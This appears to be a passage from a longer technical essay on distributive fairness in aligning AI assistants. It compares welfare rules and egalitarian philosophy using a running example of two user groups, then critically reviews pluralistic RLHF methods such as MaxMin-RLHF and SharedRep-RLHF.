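Suppose the developer has settled on a zero and a unit, so the numbers in the running example really are comparable. The developer still needs a rule for combining them. With $n$ people and $u_i$ for person $i$'s utility under a policy, the three best-known rules score the policy by

$$\text{average: } \frac1n\sum_i u_i, \qquad \text{maximin: } \min_i u_i, \qquad \text{Nash welfare: } \Big(\prod_i u_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

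For a fixed population, the average and the sum rank policies the same way. Taking the $n$th root leaves the Nash ranking unchanged and puts the score on the same scale as the utilities. In the example, 70 people share one utility and 30 share another, so Nash welfare is $u_M^{0.7}\,u_N^{0.3}$.

| Policy | Utility (M, N) | Average | Lowest | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1 | **7.3** | 1 | 5.0 |
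| B | 7, 5 | 6.4 | 5 | **6.3** |
| C | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The three rules select three different policies. Nash welfare ranks B highest because it depends on proportional changes in utility. Moving from A to B cuts the utility of M's members by 30% and multiplies that of N's members by five. On a logarithmic scale, M's loss is 0.7 × ln(10/7) = 0.25 and N's gain is 0.3 × ln 5 = 0.48. Moving from B to C would raise N's utility by only 10%, a gain of 0.03, and cut M's by 21%, a loss of 0.17.

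Maximin ranks policies only by how well off the worst-off are. If a fifth policy gave M a 7 and N a 4, maximin would rank it level with D, although the fifth policy is better for 70 people and worse for nobody. Leximin avoids this by comparing the worst-off people under each policy and, if they tie, the second worst-off, then the third, until there is a difference. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes the same procedure, applied to typical members of social classes, as the lexical version of his "difference principle". He doubts that real institutions will often need the tie-breaks.

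### Rules between the sum and maximin

A single formula, the power mean, links the three rules:

$$W_p = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$, this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes Nash welfare, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest utility. In the example, A wins when $p$ is above about 0.52, B wins when $p$ is between about −12 and 0.52, and C wins when $p$ is lower than that.

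Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use a transformation that makes the formula easier to interpret. Ranking policies by $W_p$ is the same as ranking them by the average of

$$\psi_p(u) = \frac{u^p-1}{p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad \psi_0(u) = \log u.$$

The slope of this function is $u^{p-1}$, which gives the value of a small gain to someone whose utility is $u$. When $p=1$, a small gain counts equally for a person with utility 1 and a person with utility 10. When $p=0$, it counts ten times as much for the person at 1, and when $p=-1$, a hundred times as much.

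Armstrong and Mattei apply this to elections where people only rank the options. They assume that each person's utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, which treats all the options alike. In a large population, the best number of points for $k$th place is then the average value of $\psi_p$ at a person's $k$th-highest utility. With four options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, maximising average utility requires 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 points, which is the Borda count. Maximising Nash welfare requires 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, so an option gains the most points by moving from last place to third.

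In the running example, Borda points give A 0.70 and B 0.67, while Nash points give A 0.70 and B 0.82. Switching from Borda to Nash points would change the winner from A to B without any new data. The theorem does not cover this case, because members of M and N vote in blocs instead of independently. The assumption about utilities also substitutes for the information on zeros and units that rankings lack.

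The generalised Gini function assigns weights by rank. It sorts people from worst-off to best-off and computes

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

With one natural choice of weights, a generalised Gini function equals the expected lower utility of two users drawn at random with replacement. In the example, both draws come from M 49% of the time, so A scores 0.49 × 10 + 0.51 × 1 = 5.41, B scores 5.98 and C scores 5.5. B also scores highest with three draws, but C scores highest with four or more. As the number of draws grows, the rule approaches maximin.

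### Axioms that separate the rules

Economists compare welfare functions by the conditions, or axioms, each one satisfies. One axiom, anonymity, requires that swapping two people's utilities leave the score unchanged. All the rules above satisfy it when they count individuals. Giving groups M and N equal weight violates it, since each member of N then counts for more than each member of M.

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle for utilities, an outcome improves when a better-off person loses some utility and a worse-off person gains the same amount, provided their ranking does not reverse. If two people's utilities change from 7 and 5 to 6.5 and 5.5, the product rises from 35 to 35.75, but the sum stays at 12 and so violates the principle. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this kind of failure in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* as their reason for replacing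 the sum with a generalised Gini function.

Independence of unaffected people requires that the ranking of two policies not depend on the utility levels of people who are equally well off under both. Suppose the assistant gains 100 new users who get a utility of 20 from every policy. The sum, leximin and Nash welfare rank the four policies as before, but the two-draw Gini function switches from B to A, which now scores 10.0 to B's 9.7. The new users are the best off, so members of M rank lower than before and their gains get more weight relative to N's.

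The remaining axioms concern changes to the scale of people's utilities. Leximin, like maximin, only compares people's utility levels, so its ranking stays the same under any change to their common scale that preserves the order of the numbers.

This invariance allows us to relabel 5 as 0, 5.5 as 10 and 7 as 11. Policy B now gives each member of M 11 and each member of N 0, while C gives everyone 10. The developer can get from B to C in two steps, each of which is an improvement. The first transfers one point from each member of M to members of N, which is better by Pigou–Dalton. The second raises everyone in N to 10, which is better by strong Pareto. C must therefore rank above B.

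A suitable relabelling exists for any gain to the worse-off group, however small, and any loss to the better-off group that does not leave it below the other. Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and this invariance. Absolute priority for the worst-off therefore follows from a mild preference for equality combined with a refusal to compare the sizes of gains and losses. A developer who trusts those comparisons can avoid giving the worst-off absolute priority.

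| Axiom | Sum | Nash welfare | Maximin | Leximin | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | Yes, if utilities are positive | Weak version only | Yes | Yes |
| Pigou–Dalton transfers improve the outcome | No, indifferent | Yes, if utilities are positive | Not always, but they never harm | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of unaffected people | Yes | Yes, if utilities are positive | No | Yes | No |
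| Each person's zero can move separately | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Each person's unit can change separately | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Only the order of levels matters | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Priority for the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations might outweigh this.

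Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, asks why helping the disabled child is more urgent than helping the healthy sibling. One answer is that it reduces the inequality between the two. Another is what he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." To test these answers, he asks whether helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if there were no healthier sibling. If it would be, inequality was not the reason. He suspects Nagel would consider it just as urgent.

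On the Priority View, a person's absolute level determines how much a benefit matters, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Mathematically, the developer passes each person's utility through a function that flattens as utility rises, then adds up the results. Nash welfare does this with the logarithm, and the other power means below $p=1$ do it with $\psi_p$. The generalised Gini function does not fit because its weights depend on who else is in the population.

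The Priority View does not specify how much extra weight the worse off should get, and Parfit admits that people have to use their judgement. In the running example, the judgement need not be precise, since B wins for every value of $p$ between about −12 and 0.52.

Rawls gave the worse off absolute priority. In his theory, fair principles are those that people would agree on without knowing their own place in society. He concluded that they would accept an inequality only if it works to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Higher pay for entrepreneurs, for example, is just if it makes unskilled workers better off than they would be without it. Before Rawls, Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to defend average utility.

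The maximin principle can be read as a claim that everyone is extremely cautious, and Harsanyi (1975) attacks it on those grounds in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He argues that someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separated the rule for cautious choice from the standard for a fair distribution and said that his reasons for the standard were completely independent of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes that he later denied that the cautious rule alone could justify the difference principle. When the alternative protects basic liberties and guarantees a social minimum, the worst outcome is not bad enough to make extreme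 caution reasonable.

A better argument for Rawls's view starts from luck. Nobody deserves to be born with talents that are in demand, so those who have them can't insist on keeping every advantage. Rawls says that the better off should not have a veto over benefits available to the least favoured. Members of M are likewise lucky that most users share their tastes. If they object that C gives them 1.5 points less than B, Rawls could answer that they still have as much as anyone else, and that B would give them more by giving N less. This argument supports giving N's complaint more weight, but it doesn't by itself show that no loss to M could outweigh that complaint.

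### Equality and having enough

Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects. The argument from luck also supports this view, and Parfit extends it in stages. If food fell from the sky onto some people's land, they would have no special claim to it. The same seems true of larger harvests if everyone works equally hard but some have more fertile soil, and of what people gain from being born with more useful talents.

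Parfit warns that the argument shows only that the lucky have no special claim to their advantages, not that everyone should end up equal. A utilitarian could accept every stage of the argument and then redistribute in whatever way produces the largest total welfare.

Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, object to how an inequality came about rather than to the inequality itself. They think someone handing out shared goods should give equal shares unless there is a reason not to, but many of them see no injustice if wind scatters the goods unequally. Their view applies more directly to an AI developer, who chooses a distribution by choosing a policy. N's members can then object to A because the developer gave them a 1 when it could have given them a 5.

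Sufficiency is the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, with only forty units available. If each person got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. He also thought that comparing themselves with others distracts people from working out what they need.

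In the running example, the answer depends heavily on the threshold:

| "Enough" means | People with enough under A, B, C, D | Selected by headcount | Selected by smallest total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70, 100, 100, 100 | B, C and D tie | B, C and D tie |
| 5 | 70, 100, 100, 0 | B and C tie | B and C tie |
| 5.5 | 70, 70, 100, 0 | C | C |
| 6 | 70, 70, 0, 0 | A and B tie | B |

With a threshold of 4, the rule ranks D level with B even though every user prefers B. With a threshold of 6, counting the people below it ranks A level with B, because members of N fall short under both and the count ignores how far. Measuring the total shortfall fixes that problem. Critics argue that sufficiency must also borrow from the Priority View and give more weight to people who are further below the threshold. Frankfurt's view is most convincing where a real threshold exists, as it does for survival,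 but preference comparisons don't identify the point at which an assistant becomes good enough.

### Levelling down

Suppose C is unavailable and the developer requires the gap between the groups to be at most 1 point. The gap is 9 under A, 2 under B and 0 under D, so only D meets the requirement. Everyone is worse off under D than under B.

Most egalitarians would agree that choosing D is a mistake. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection concerns the narrower question of whether D is better than B in any respect. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one way, even when everyone loses. By the same reasoning, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better than leaving only some people blind, which many people find absurd.

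One reply is that equality is one value among several. A developer who takes this view could score policies by average utility minus $\lambda$ times the gap between the groups. At $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 2.8, B 5.4, C 5.5 and D 4. This developer chooses C, giving up 0.9 points of average utility for more equality, but chooses B over D if C is unavailable.

Such a developer can avoid levelling down altogether. Where M is the better-off group, giving each of its members one more point raises the average by 0.7 and the gap by 1, so the gain always outweighs the extra inequality if $\lambda$ is below 0.7. Parfit argues more generally that when a change makes some people better off and nobody worse off, a large increase in inequality requires large benefits, so the two grow roughly together. He calls people Moderate egalitarians if they think the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such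 cases, and Strong egalitarians if they think the inequality sometimes outweighs the benefits. A fixed limit on the gap can be harsher than either view, because it doesn't limit how much people may have to give up to satisfy it.

Parfit (2012) later argued that the objection applies to Moderates even if they reach the right overall verdict. They still count the equality of D in its favour, and a theory can be implausible because of what it counts as a reason.

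The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this implication. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, but that nobody should bring it about. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he responds to the objection by challenging the assumption that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. Most people think it would be bad if the worst murderers fared better than saints, even if nobody suffered as a result. Parfit uses a simpler case, in which murderers escape the punishment they deserve. If that can be bad without being bad for anyone, inequality might be too. Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

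Deontic egalitarians avoid the problem more easily, because they can say that N has a claim to be raised towards M's level but no claim that M be brought down. The problem does not arise on the Priority View, since lowering M's utility achieves nothing. A developer whose training objective limits the gap therefore takes a more controversial position than one who gives extra weight to the worse-off group, although both may describe their aim as fairness.

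### Tiny gains and people whom nothing satisfies

Suppose one policy gives 99 people a score of 10 and one person a 5, and another gives all 100 people a 5.01. Maximin selects the second, so 99 people lose 4.99 points each and one person gains 0.01. A power mean selects it only if $p$ is below about −2,300.

Harsanyi applies the difference principle to two cases. In the first, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months from treatment. The principle seems to require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In the second, a society can either teach advanced mathematics to someone gifted and passionate about it or provide training that would slightly help a person with a severe learning disability. The principle favours the training, however small its benefit.

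Rawls had several answers. His principle applies to a society's basic institutions, alongside other principles that protect liberty and opportunity, so it was not meant to tell a doctor whom to treat. He also thought that people's prospects within those institutions are "close-knit", meaning that no group's prospects can change without changing everyone else's. On this view, if the better off stand to gain a great deal, part of that gain can be passed on to the worst-off, so the choice between a tiny gain and a huge loss will not come up.

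That answer works better for a government, which can tax entrepreneurs and spend the money on unskilled workers, than for a developer. A developer choosing between two finished models cannot transfer utility from one user to another, and there may be no model in between. Applying Rawls's maximin rule to a training objective also means using it without the conditions that he thought made it reasonable.

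Rawls's more principled answer draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. On this reading, denying something to the worst off because others would gain more treats them merely as means. Harsanyi replies that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities, which does not happen when a person fails to receive a resource. He adds that if the idea did stretch that far, it would count even more strongly against sacrificing one person's vital need to another person's trivial one. His reply to the Kantian argument seems right, but his examples count only against giving the worst off absolute priority. A rule such as Nash welfare also favours the worse off but avoids the problem in the tiny-gain case.

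A different problem arises if no policy satisfies one of the users. If a 101st user gets 0.2 from D and 0.1 from A, B and C, that user is the worst-off under every policy, so maximin and leximin both select D for everyone. Nash welfare would select D only if D gave this user nearly $10^{20}$ times as much as B does. If the user got exactly 0 from every policy, neither Nash welfare nor maximin could rank the four policies, because both would score them all 0. Leximin would compare the other users and select C.

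The developer could instead apply maximin to people's losses, measuring each person's loss against the policy that is best for them. The dissatisfied user never loses more than 0.1, so the rule selects B, as it would without this user. Rawls avoids the problem by judging how well off people are from their share of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than from their satisfaction. People who have plenty of these goods but remain unhappy do not count as the least advantaged. A developer who took this approach would have to stop using stated preferences to measure who is badly off.

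### People or groups

Rawls applies his principle to a representative member of each social class, which also prevents one unusual person from determining the result. A developer could likewise compare groups by their members' average utility. This has made no difference to maximin so far, because preferences are identical within M and within N.

Now suppose N is more varied. A new policy gives a 7 to everyone in M and to 24 members of N, but a 1 to the other six members of N. Maximin over groups selects this policy over C because N's average is 5.8, which doesn't reveal the six low scores. Maximin over individuals selects C, since those six people would get a 5.5 instead of a 1. Nash welfare over individuals includes their scores separately but still selects the new policy, by about 6.2 to 5.5.

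Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model users who belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes on every feature of a response. Each user departs from their cluster's usual taste on each feature with some probability. An assistant that knows only a user's cluster does best on average by giving everyone in that cluster the same typical response. With ten features and a 20% chance of departing on each, the response matches users' tastes on an average of eight features in both clusters, so there is no inequality between the groups. But for about 3% of the users in each cluster, the response would be wrong on at least half the features.

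The assistant can ask users about their preferences, though questions take up their time. Park and colleagues find that a designer who is more averse to inequality should have the assistant ask more questions. Asking too many also levels down. In their basic model, each question lowers a user's utility by as much as one correct feature raises it, so asking about nine of the ten features would leave everyone with a utility of at most 1.

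Using groups is practical because averaging reduces measurement error. Suppose the developer's estimate of each person's utility is typically off by about one point. The lowest estimate will be around 3.0 on average under C, where all 100 users have a true utility of 5.5, and also under B, so it mostly reflects measurement error. Averaging over the 30 members of N reduces the error to about 0.2 points, provided the individual errors are unrelated.

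A drawback of comparing groups is that someone has to decide which groups count. Sorting users by age may identify a different worst-off group from sorting them by language, and an elderly speaker of a minority language may do badly even if both groups do well on average. Averages for smaller groups hide fewer badly-off users, but they are harder to measure, and a group of one brings back the problem of the user whom nothing satisfies. A compromise is to score a policy by the average utility of its worst-off tenth of users, whoever they are. The policy that leaves six people with a 1 then scores 3.4, well below C's 5.5, and no single person determines the result.

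The unit of comparison can also be smaller than a person. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole or to those who are worse off at the time. Rawls and, for the most part, Nagel choose whole lives. For an AI assistant, the corresponding choice is whether to compare people over all their use of it or prompt by prompt.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the best response for group M gives its members a 10 and group N a 2. On the second, the best response for N reverses those scores. Each prompt also has a compromise response that gives everyone a 5.5. Maximin applied to each prompt selects the compromise both times, so everyone averages 5.5. Giving each group its favourite response on one of the prompts would raise everyone's average to 6. A developer who protects the worst-off on every prompt can therefore leave every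 user worse off overall.

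## Training methods that optimise a distributive rule

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, which discards the information that a distributive rule such as maximin needs. The most direct remedy is to fit a reward model for each group and combine their scores using the rule. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this for maximin in *MaxMin-RLHF*, and later researchers have extended their method and used it as a baseline.

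### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Write $r_u$ for the reward model of group $u$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

which is the standard RLHF objective with the lowest group's average reward in place of the pooled reward.

Preference datasets seldom say which group an annotator belongs to, so the method first has to find the groups. It uses expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between sorting people into groups and refitting a model of each group. The developer decides how many groups to look for, starts with one reward model for each, and proceeds as follows:

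1. For each annotator, calculate how probable all of that person's answers are under each reward model, and assign the person to the model that makes them most probable.
2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, using the ordinary logistic loss.
3. Repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
4. Calculate each group's average reward under the current policy and find the group with the lowest.
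5. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual drift penalty, and return to step 4.

The sorting works only if each annotator has answered several questions. Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's answers a probability of 0.6 and the other gives each 0.5. After one answer, the evidence favours the first model by a factor of only 1.2. After ten answers the factor is about 6, and after thirty it is over 200. The questions must also be ones that the groups tend to answer differently. In the running example, asking people to compare B with D doesn't help sort them, because everyone prefers B.

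If the developer starts from policy A, N has the lower average reward (1, against 10 for M), so the first updates favour the responses N prefers. N does no better than M under any of the four policies, so with a weak drift penalty the updates keep favouring N until the model produces C.

Step 4 compares the groups' rewards directly, but the preference comparisons used to train each reward model don't fix its zero point. Developers therefore have to put the reward models on a common scale before step 4, and their choice of scale can determine the outcome.

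The number of groups matters for a similar reason. If N contained two factions with opposite tastes and the developer looked for only two groups in the whole population, at least one of the resulting reward models would average over people who disagree. The policy updates would then protect that average, which could leave one faction badly off.

### The lower bound

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the average reward of group $u$ under policy $\pi$, minus the drift penalty. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that maximises $F_u$, and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ the policy that standard RLHF trains on everyone's comparisons. The theorem states that

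$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}}) \;\ge\; c\,\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big), \qquad\text{where}\quad c = \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}.$$

The left-hand side is what group $u$ loses by not having a policy of its own. The remaining symbols are:

- $\eta(u)$, the share of the preference data that comes from group $u$.
- $\epsilon$, a measure of how unusual the group's preferences are. It is the distance between group $u$ and some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group except $u$. On a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference between their chances of picking the first response.
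- $D$, the greatest length of the feature vector that describes a prompt and response. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of these features.
- $\lambda_\psi$, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is close to zero if some features are nearly redundant.
- $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty.
- $L_\pi$, which is one divided by the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response.

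With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. The bound grows as a group's share of the data shrinks. If N's share fell from 50% to 1%, $1-\eta(u)$ would rise from 0.5 to 0.99, so the bound would only about double.

In some populations, a single reward plainly serves people badly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any group loses anything. This happens when three groups all differ from one another by the same amount, because $\epsilon$ is then zero for each of them.

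The published proof also supports a weaker result than the one stated. It uses the square of the difference between the pooled reward and the group's reward, but does not square the lower bound on that difference. Correcting this replaces $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ with $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\eta(u) = 0.3$, the bound becomes about seven times smaller. Other steps also need correcting, including the dependence on $\beta$.

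There is a simpler and exact formula for the gap. The solution to the RLHF objective implies that $r_u$ equals $\beta\log(\pi_u/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting this into $F_u$ gives

$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u\big).$$

This holds for any policy $\pi$, however the developer trained it. A group's gap is zero only if $\pi$ is that group's own best policy, so two groups with different best policies can't both have a gap of zero. The result is therefore an argument against using any one policy for both groups, including the one that MaxMin-RLHF produces, and not against averaging in particular.

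If the four policies in the running example are four responses to one prompt, with equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, M's best policy would produce A 94% of the time. N's would produce C 54% of the time and B 33%.

| Shared policy always produces | Gap for M | Gap for N |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 5.11 |
| B | 3.06 | 1.11 |
| C | 4.56 | 0.61 |

Averaging tends to put most of the gap on the minority, as A does here. Maximin selects C, which puts most of the gap on M. A developer who wanted to minimise the larger gap would choose B of the three. The theorem measures how much a group loses compared with its own best policy, while the algorithm raises the lowest reward, and these two aims can favour different policies.

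### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

In the smaller of two language-model experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of the comparisons came from a majority that preferred positive reviews and 20% from a minority that preferred short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

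These preferences differ but don't conflict, since a review can easily be both positive and short. The experiment shows that the method can find a policy that suits both groups when one exists, but not what happens when one group's gain is the other's loss.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, and groups whose preferences did conflict. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer one of two styles. The three pairs of styles were answers for a primary-school pupil or for a specialist with a PhD, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth round of expectation-maximisation, the method had sorted every user into the correct group.

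For the first pair of styles, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were the same size. Accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

The team then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs of styles.

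| Training method | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF improves the smaller group's win rate by nearly 12 points over the baseline with the most unequal groups, without lowering the larger group's. But there is only one MaxMin result for each pair of styles, and the sorting experiment used equal numbers of users from both groups. If the policy was also trained on equal groups, the fair comparison is with the equal-groups baseline, over which its advantage is only about 4 points for one group and 1 for the other. With only 50 prompts, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

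One policy can beat the original model both for people who want friendly answers and for people who want unfriendly ones, which is also odd. Part of the improvement may come from better answers overall, which GPT-4 would score higher under either instruction.

Simulated annotators are also unusually easy to sort into groups. GPT-4 follows the same instruction on every prompt, while a real person might want a short answer about a train time and a long one about a diagnosis. Annotators who vary like this would be harder to sort, and the groups might change from topic to topic.

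### Groups that supply little data

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model on that group's comparisons alone, so its reward models are least reliable for the groups that supply the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reproduced the GPT-2 experiment with smaller and smaller minorities and found that the minority's results got worse as its share fell. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data, the share used in the original experiment, before it did roughly as well as the majority.

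Their remedy assumes that groups have something in common. Suppose $d$ features describe each response. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate list of $d$ weights for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead writes a group's weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where the columns of the matrix $B$ are $K$ traits, such as brevity or correctness, that the method learns from everyone's comparisons. The vector $w_u$ records how much group $u$ cares about each trait. With 1,000 features and two traits, a small group's data has to determine only two numbers, which must add up to one, instead of a thousand. The policy is then trained with the same maximin objective, except that the method subtracts a penalty for responses unlike those in the data, because its estimates of their reward are less reliable.

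The main theorem compares the policies that the two methods would train for group $u$ on its own. Let $\text{Loss}_u$ be how far such a policy's average reward falls below the best possible for that group. If the two methods produce different policies, then with high probability

$$\text{Loss}_u(\text{MaxMin}) - \text{Loss}_u(\text{SharedRep}) \;\ge\; \rho_{\min}\,\xi_u - 2\,\eta_N\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x)].$$

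Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt. Every reward model that the method allows must have a reward gap of $\xi_u$ between responses to at least one prompt. The margin of error $\eta_N$ shrinks as the total number of comparisons $N$ grows, and $\kappa$ is large when MaxMin's responses are unlike those in the data. With enough data the second term vanishes, and SharedRep-RLHF does better by $\rho_{\min}\xi_u$.

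The reward models that the theorem allows include one that gives every response the same score. Under that model the gap is zero, so $\xi_u$ is zero too, and the theorem guarantees no advantage unless the researchers narrow the set of models.

The margin of error has a related problem, because it depends on everyone's comparisons together and not on how many come from group $u$. Taken literally, it would apply even to a group that supplied no comparisons, although the data could not then show how much that group cares about each trait. Sharing reduces the amount of data a small group must supply, but the group must still supply some.

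Mukherjee and colleagues simulated two groups on each of three tasks and scored the trained policies by each group's true preferences. On film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority mostly wanted a positive tone but gave some weight to brevity. On school maths problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted short answers and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning. In the dialogue task, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. They trained GPT-2 and two other models with between one and two billion parameters.

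| Task and minority share | MaxMin-RLHF (minority, majority) | SharedRep-RLHF (minority, majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590, 0.445 | 0.687, 0.693 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673, 0.523 | 0.725, 0.750 |
| Maths, 1% | 0.239, 0.405 | 0.310, 0.598 |
| Maths, 20% | 0.296, 0.522 | 0.270, 0.599 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038, −0.119 | 0.017, −0.329 |

Sharing helped both groups on film reviews, where both preferred brevity. On the maths problems, it helped the minority at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority at 15% and 20%. The reason may be that shared traits make up for missing data but limit how much the groups' modelled preferences can differ, which does more harm than good once a group supplies enough data of its own. However, MaxMin-RLHF's score for the minority was 0.239 at a 1% share and only 0.137 at 5%, which suggests that results vary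 considerably between training runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues judge success mainly by the smaller group's score. The maximin objective is the lowest group score, which in the dialogue task was the majority's. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score slightly but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, so it did worse on the objective that both methods try to maximise.

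### Sum, Nash and maximin with known parties

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that estimates a reward for each party, which can be one person or a group. The method then chooses the policy that maximises the average, the Nash welfare or the minimum of the parties' expected rewards. The analysis assumes that the developer knows which party each comparison comes from. Every party has equal weight, whatever its size, so maximising the average selects B if the parties are the two groups and A if they are the 100 users.

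Their opening example shows why the labels matter. Half the population values three responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons tie on every pair, so they provide no basis for a single reward model to rank the responses, and it may favour either extreme. With a separate reward for each half, both Nash welfare and maximin select the middle response. The sum still ranks all three equally, because each has an average utility of ½.

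Nash welfare needs positive utilities, so the researchers define party $m$'s reward as

$$R_m(x,y) = \theta_m\cdot\phi(x,y) + C_0,$$

where $\phi$ is a vector of known features and $C_0$ is a constant large enough to keep every reward above zero. Comparisons can't reveal the right value for this constant. It has no effect on the sum or on maximin, since it raises everyone's reward equally. But the researchers acknowledge that different values can lead to different policies.

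In the running example with 100 parties, Nash welfare selects B. If the developer adds a constant of 5 to every utility, Nash welfare selects A instead, because gains and losses are proportionally smaller when everyone starts from a higher level. As the constant grows, Nash welfare approaches the plain average. A developer who picks a large constant just to keep the utilities positive will therefore weaken the priority that the rule is meant to give the worse off.

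Zhong and colleagues handle uncertainty pessimistically. They work out a range of rewards that fit each party's data, and judge each policy by the least favourable rewards within those ranges. Suppose the developer estimates N's utility as 5 under B, give or take 1, and as 5.5 under C, give or take 3, because N's annotators saw few responses like C's. If M's utilities are known exactly, pessimistic maximin gives B a score of 4 and C a score of 2.5, so it selects B. This prevents a lucky overestimate from deciding the outcome, but a group can miss out on the policy it likes best because it wasn't asked enough about that policy.

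The method saves data in much the same way as SharedRep-RLHF, by assuming that all the parties' weights depend on the same $r$ combinations of the $d$ features. If each party supplies $n$ comparisons and there are $M$ parties, the error in each party's estimated reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term under the root is the cost of learning a party's own tastes, and it doesn't shrink as other parties join. The second is the party's share of the cost of learning the common features. Fitting each party separately would put roughly $d$ in place of the whole bracket.

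With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 3$, the second term is about 620 for 100 parties and about 62 for 1,000. The corresponding figure for separate fitting is 1,000, so sharing helps a little with 100 parties and a great deal with 1,000. With only two parties, and so at most two combinations, the term is about 14,000, and the bound gives no reason to expect any benefit. SharedRep-RLHF improved results for two groups in some experiments, but this theory doesn't explain why.

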